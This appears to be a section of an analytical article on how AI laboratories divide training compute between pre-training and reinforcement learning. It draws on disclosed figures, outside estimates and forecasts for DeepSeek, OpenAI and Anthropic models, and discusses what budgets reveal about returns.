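Laboratories could measure the base model's share of progress much better than outsiders can, because they have the base model behind each release and intermediate versions from the RL run, and they can fix the number of tokens a model may use. They could measure the effects of pretraining and RL, and how much the two reinforce each other, by giving an old and a new base model the same RL and then testing both at several lengths of reasoning. The loss series that OpenAI and Anthropic published in late 2026 cover only pretraining.

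## What laboratories spend on each stage

A laboratory that has compared the returns on pre-training and RL in its own models will presumably spend accordingly, so its budget may reflect unpublished results. Leading developers appear to have moved most of their training compute from pre-training to RL since 2024, but many of the figures supporting this are estimates by outsiders.

### Early reasoning models

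The clearest disclosed figure is for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a version of R1 trained with RL alone. Its RL training used 100,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia H800 chips, which Khatri and colleagues give as 3.75% of its pre-training compute. The table compares this with three figures from Epoch AI's 2025 article *How far can reasoning models scale*.

| Model | RL compute | Relative to pre-training | Who supplied the figures |
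|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 100,000 H800-hours | 3.75% | DeepSeek |
| DeepSeek-R1 | about $6 \times 10^{23}$ operations | about 20% | Ege Erdil, an outside analyst |
| Llama-Nemotron Ultra | 140,000 H100-hours | under 1% | Nvidia (hours), Epoch AI (share) |
| Phi-4-reasoning | under $10^{20}$ operations | under 0.01% | Epoch AI, from Microsoft's report |

Erdil's estimate for R1 looks too high. At full 16-bit speed, 100,000 H800-hours supply only about $3.6 \times 10^{23}$ operations, and RL runs far below full speed because generating text leaves much of a chip idle. R1 would have needed several times as many GPU-hours as R1-Zero to reach that estimate.

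The idle time also makes RL's share of GPU-hours larger than its share of operations. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assume that RL achieves 5 to 20% of a chip's peak speed, compared with 15 to 35% for pre-training. R1-Zero's RL took about 1.3% as many operations as its pre-training if both stages ran at the low end of these ranges, and about 2.1% if both ran at the high end.

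Another reason the shares for Nemotron and Phi-4 are low is that much of the RL behind these models' abilities took place at other companies. Before RL, Nvidia fine-tuned its model on data from R1, and Microsoft used data from OpenAI's o3-mini.

OpenAI has disclosed a ratio but no amounts. A chart from its launch of o3 shows ten times as much training compute for o3 as for o1, but the presenters didn't say which stage of training this covered. Epoch AI infers that it was RL, because the earliest version of o1 on the chart used a ten-thousandth of o3's compute and already scored about 25% on AIME. A model trained with that little compute in total would have done very badly at competition mathematics. Khatri and colleagues cite xAI for a similar increase from Grok 3 to Grok 4. These statements suggest that RL compute is growing, but they don't establish how large it is relative to pre-training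 compute, since a tenfold increase could take it from 0.5% to 5% or from 10% to 100%.

### GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025, with a much larger base model than GPT-4's and no reasoning training. GPT-5 followed in August with reasoning training and, by outside estimates, less total training compute than GPT-4.5. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, GPT-5 would have needed $10^{27}$ operations of pre-training to continue the usual hundredfold growth between numbered GPT models.

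Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes the drop to post-training being much less expensive to scale up than pre-training at the time. Most earlier models had used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. If GPT-4.5 had cost $200 million to pre-train and $2 million to post-train (illustrative figures, not OpenAI's), tripling the post-training would have cost another $4 million, while tripling the pre-training would have cost another $400 million. New reasoning methods made tripling the post-training at least as useful as tripling the pre-training. Epoch AI estimates that these methods let a developer match a model's performance with about a tenth of its pre-training compute, although the saving varies by benchmark and the estimate is based on limited data.

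This explains why OpenAI would favor post-training, but not why it didn't apply the new methods to GPT-4.5. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI didn't have enough time, compute for experiments or problems to train the model on. Each experiment takes more compute on a larger model. Anthropic's models were also better than OpenAI's at coding, and many people had expected a GPT-5 as early as November 2023. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer he believes OpenAI considered GPT-4.5 worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller model, and saw this as a disaster.

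The choice of GPT-5's size reflects deadlines as well as expected returns. It is evidence about returns only from a starting point where post-training took about 1% of the compute. At that level of spending, the next dollar can bring excellent returns even if returns diminish quickly. The comparison with GPT-4.5 also covers only the final training runs. OpenAI's spending on compute for research and development rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, so GPT-5 probably took more compute to develop than GPT-4.5.

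Epoch AI expected GPT-6 to use more training compute than GPT-4.5, once OpenAI had learned to scale up post-training. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham measured a faster fall in OpenAI's pre-training loss from early 2026. This is consistent with a return to larger runs, but better data could also explain it.

### How long RL could outgrow the budget

According to Epoch AI's forecast for reasoning models, RL compute was growing tenfold every three to five months, if the jump from o1 to o3 was typical, while the total compute of the largest training runs was growing about fourfold a year. Because RL compute is part of that total, it can't keep growing faster than the total for long.

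Let $s$ be RL compute at the start, as a fraction of the compute in the largest training runs, and let $m$ be the number of months in which it grows tenfold. RL reaches the size of those runs after $t$ months, where

$$s \cdot 10^{t/m} = 4^{t/12}, \qquad t = \frac{\log_{10}(1/s)}{1/m - (\log_{10}4)/12}.$$

The table gives $t$ in months. The 0.6% row uses Erdil's estimate for R1 and a largest run of $10^{26}$ operations.

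| Starting fraction | Tenfold every 3 months | Every 4 months | Every 5 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2.5 | 3.5 | 4.7 |
| 3.75% | 5.0 | 7.1 | 9.5 |
| 0.6% | 7.8 | 11.1 | 14.8 |
| 0.1% | 10.6 | 15.0 | 20.0 |

The date depends on the logarithm of the starting fraction, so a large error in that fraction moves the date by only a few months. The growth rate is the weakest input because it comes from a single pair of models. Epoch AI concluded that RL compute would probably catch up with the largest runs by 2026. From then on, it could grow only as fast as total compute, and progress in reasoning might slow.

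The share of compute that goes to RL did rise about as far as the forecast implies. Lambert shows an estimate by SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm, of how Anthropic and OpenAI's combined compute is divided. Between the first quarter of 2024 and the last quarter of 2026, pre-training fell from 67% to 7% of the total, while post-training and RL rose from 5% to 55%. The figures for the later quarters are projections. At 55%, moving all other compute to RL, including what is used to serve customers, would less than double RL's compute.

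Laboratories probably still bought more compute for pre-training than before, even though its share of spending fell. Josh You's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts Anthropic's spending at nearly 10 billion dollars in the third quarter of 2026, up from 433 million in all of 2023, and OpenAI's growth at about threefold a year. If the combined total grew three- to fourfold a year, it rose 21- to 45-fold over the eleven quarters. Spending on pre-training would then have risen two- to fivefold, and spending on post-training more than 200-fold.

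On average, then, post-training grew seven- to tenfold a year. Tenfold every four months would be a thousandfold a year, so the pace from o1 to o3 can't have lasted long. Epoch AI was right that RL would soon reach the limit of the total budget, but the average growth was far slower than the rate it extrapolated.

There is less evidence of the predicted slowdown in progress. OpenAI's loss has been falling faster, and METR estimates that Anthropic's AI research has sped up over the past year. Epoch AI had allowed for this, saying that improvements in data and algorithms might account for most of the progress in reasoning models and could continue after compute growth slowed.

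### Why RL takes so much compute

RL spending has grown partly because each attempt costs more. Lambert cites Microsoft AI's measurements of a million attempts from one day of a production run. The median mathematics or science problem took 7 minutes and a single turn, while the median software-engineering task took 93 minutes and 249 turns. Many tasks also need another language model to grade the result because no simple program can check it.

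OpenAI estimated that safety monitoring adds about 20% to the compute used to run the monitored models. Graders and monitors can be worth the extra compute, but they increase the budget without giving the policy more attempts to learn from.

The 55% share is also much higher than RL's share in the best splits from the chess experiments, which was roughly 20 to 28% of compute. If Anthropic and OpenAI were following the logarithmic formula from those budget calculations, a split of 55 to 7 would mean that a tenfold increase in post-training compute helps about eight times as much as a tenfold increase in pre-training compute. That would be a remarkable return, but the figures cover whole companies rather than single training runs. A company may train many specialist models on one base model and spend heavily on experiments that never become products.

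Denain and Wu estimated how much of the research budget final training runs use, counting both pre-training and post-training.

| Company | Spending on research and development compute | Share for final training runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (2024) | 5 billion dollars | 9.6% |
| MiniMax (Q4 2024 to Q3 2025) | 141 million dollars | 22.6% |
| Z.ai (second half of 2024 to first half of 2025) | 216 million dollars | 12.3% |

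The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data, basic research and models that the companies never released. MiniMax and Z.ai are much smaller Chinese developers, so the pattern isn't limited to OpenAI. Because 77 to 90% of the money went to things other than the final training runs, nobody can work out from a company's total how much it spent on each stage of training a released model.

### Claude models below 10²⁶ operations

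The most informative recent disclosure about training compute came from Kaplan, who wrote on December 4, 2026 that algorithmic progress has driven most of the growth in model capabilities in recent years. He said that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than $10^{26}$ operations, and that public estimates had typically been too high. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) reports that Anthropic clarified that the $10^{26}$ figure includes post-training and RL.

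Epoch AI forecast that RL would reach the scale of the largest training runs, which already exceeded $10^{26}$ operations in 2025. Most of the 2026 Claude models used less than $10^{26}$ operations for both stages together, so their RL fell short of the forecast level. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, thinks Anthropic's larger Mythos and Fable models probably used more.

The disclosure also bears on a prediction by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. In January 2025 he wrote that every company was still spending little on RL, that raising spending from 0.1 million dollars to 1 million was enough for huge gains, and that companies were working to raise it to hundreds of millions and billions. DeepSeek-V3, the base model for R1, took about $3 \times 10^{24}$ operations and 6 million dollars to train. At that rate, $10^{26}$ operations cost about 200 million dollars. RL costs more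 per operation because its chips sit idle more, but Anthropic is still probably not spending billions on the RL stage of a typical 2026 Claude model.

Forecasters who rely on compute alone usually estimate a future model's training compute from chip supplies or past growth, then infer the model's ability from that compute. Kaplan's statement weakens both steps.

The number of chips a company owns is a poor guide to how many it used for one model, as Nesov's revision illustrates. He had guessed that Anthropic pre-trained its Claude Opus 4 models with about $3 \times 10^{26}$ operations, on hardware equivalent to 50,000 H100 chips. After the disclosure, he halved the hardware estimate to 25,000.

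Extrapolating from past growth can also overstate a model's training compute. Epoch AI noted in 2025 that the largest training runs had been growing fivefold a year, or 56-fold over the two and a half years after GPT-4. Yet most of the best-performing models in that period, including o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, used less than three times GPT-4's compute. Assuming that the best models were also the largest would have overestimated their compute almost twentyfold.

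The second step depends on effective compute, which is the actual number of operations multiplied by how efficiently the algorithms use them. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) puts scores from many benchmarks on one scale and estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. If actual compute grows fourfold a year, effective compute grows 24-fold. If actual compute stays flat, effective compute still grows sixfold, which is 56% as fast on a logarithmic scale. At the same pace, a result that takes $10^{27}$ operations today would take $10^{26}$ in about 15 months.

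A forecaster who counted only operations would therefore wrongly predict stagnation whenever training runs stopped growing. Rules with a fixed compute threshold have the same problem. A rule that applied only above $10^{26}$ operations would not have covered most of the year's Claude models. Nesov points out that we can't tell whether this matters without a separate estimate of how much compute dangerous abilities require.

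Compute still matters to such forecasts, because researchers need it to find better algorithms. Kaplan calls it "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which software progress is proportional to

$$(\text{research labor})^{0.55} \times (\text{research compute})^{0.45}.$$

With the same labor, four times the research compute would make progress 1.9 times as fast. METR attributes 80% of Anthropic's recent acceleration to AI itself, but Tadepalli lowers this to less than half after accounting for the growth in research compute. The exponents are assumptions, but the argument suggests that a company's total research compute may predict its progress better than the size of its final training runs does.

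Kaplan's statement doesn't show which stage has better returns, since algorithmic progress can come from either. A more efficient pre-training method and a more stable RL recipe both let a developer do more with the same number of operations.

### What a budget can reveal about returns

Even from an accurate budget, we could infer little about how quickly returns diminish. Under the logarithmic formula, the best split between pre-training and RL depends only on the ratio of their returns. RL's share could therefore rise because RL had improved or because pre-training had begun to run short of good text.

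Companies also copy one another. Denain and Wu describe how ideas spread through publications and rumors, and how developers behind the frontier can train on the leaders' outputs. Anthropic accused MiniMax of extracting more than 13 million exchanges from Claude for this purpose. If five companies move compute to RL because OpenAI's o1 did well, their decisions are closer to one piece of evidence than to five.

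Other decisions have little to do with expected returns. According to *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026), Anthropic delayed the pre-training of its next model by six weeks in late November 2026 over concerns about AI systems improving themselves. Kaplan warns that a limit on pre-training loss might lead laboratories to train smaller base models and put more optimization into post-training. RL's share of spending would then rise because of the limit.

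Companies also choose what to disclose. According to a note on Willison's blog (2025), Anthropic told a commentator in March 2025 that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had cost a few tens of millions of dollars, that it was not a $10^{26}$-operation model, and that future models would be much bigger. Outsiders who relied on the remark about future models would have had reason to guess too high for 2026. MiniMax and Z.ai disclosed their research spending when they listed their shares in Hong Kong, and Denain and Wu hope that OpenAI, SpaceX and Anthropic will do the same if they go public.

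Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* has since proposed regular public disclosure of three measurements, including how compute is allocated, and gives a snapshot of the company's own figures. Anthropic plans to let embedded outside evaluators monitor these measurements, and expects the numbers to change if laboratories agree to slow down.
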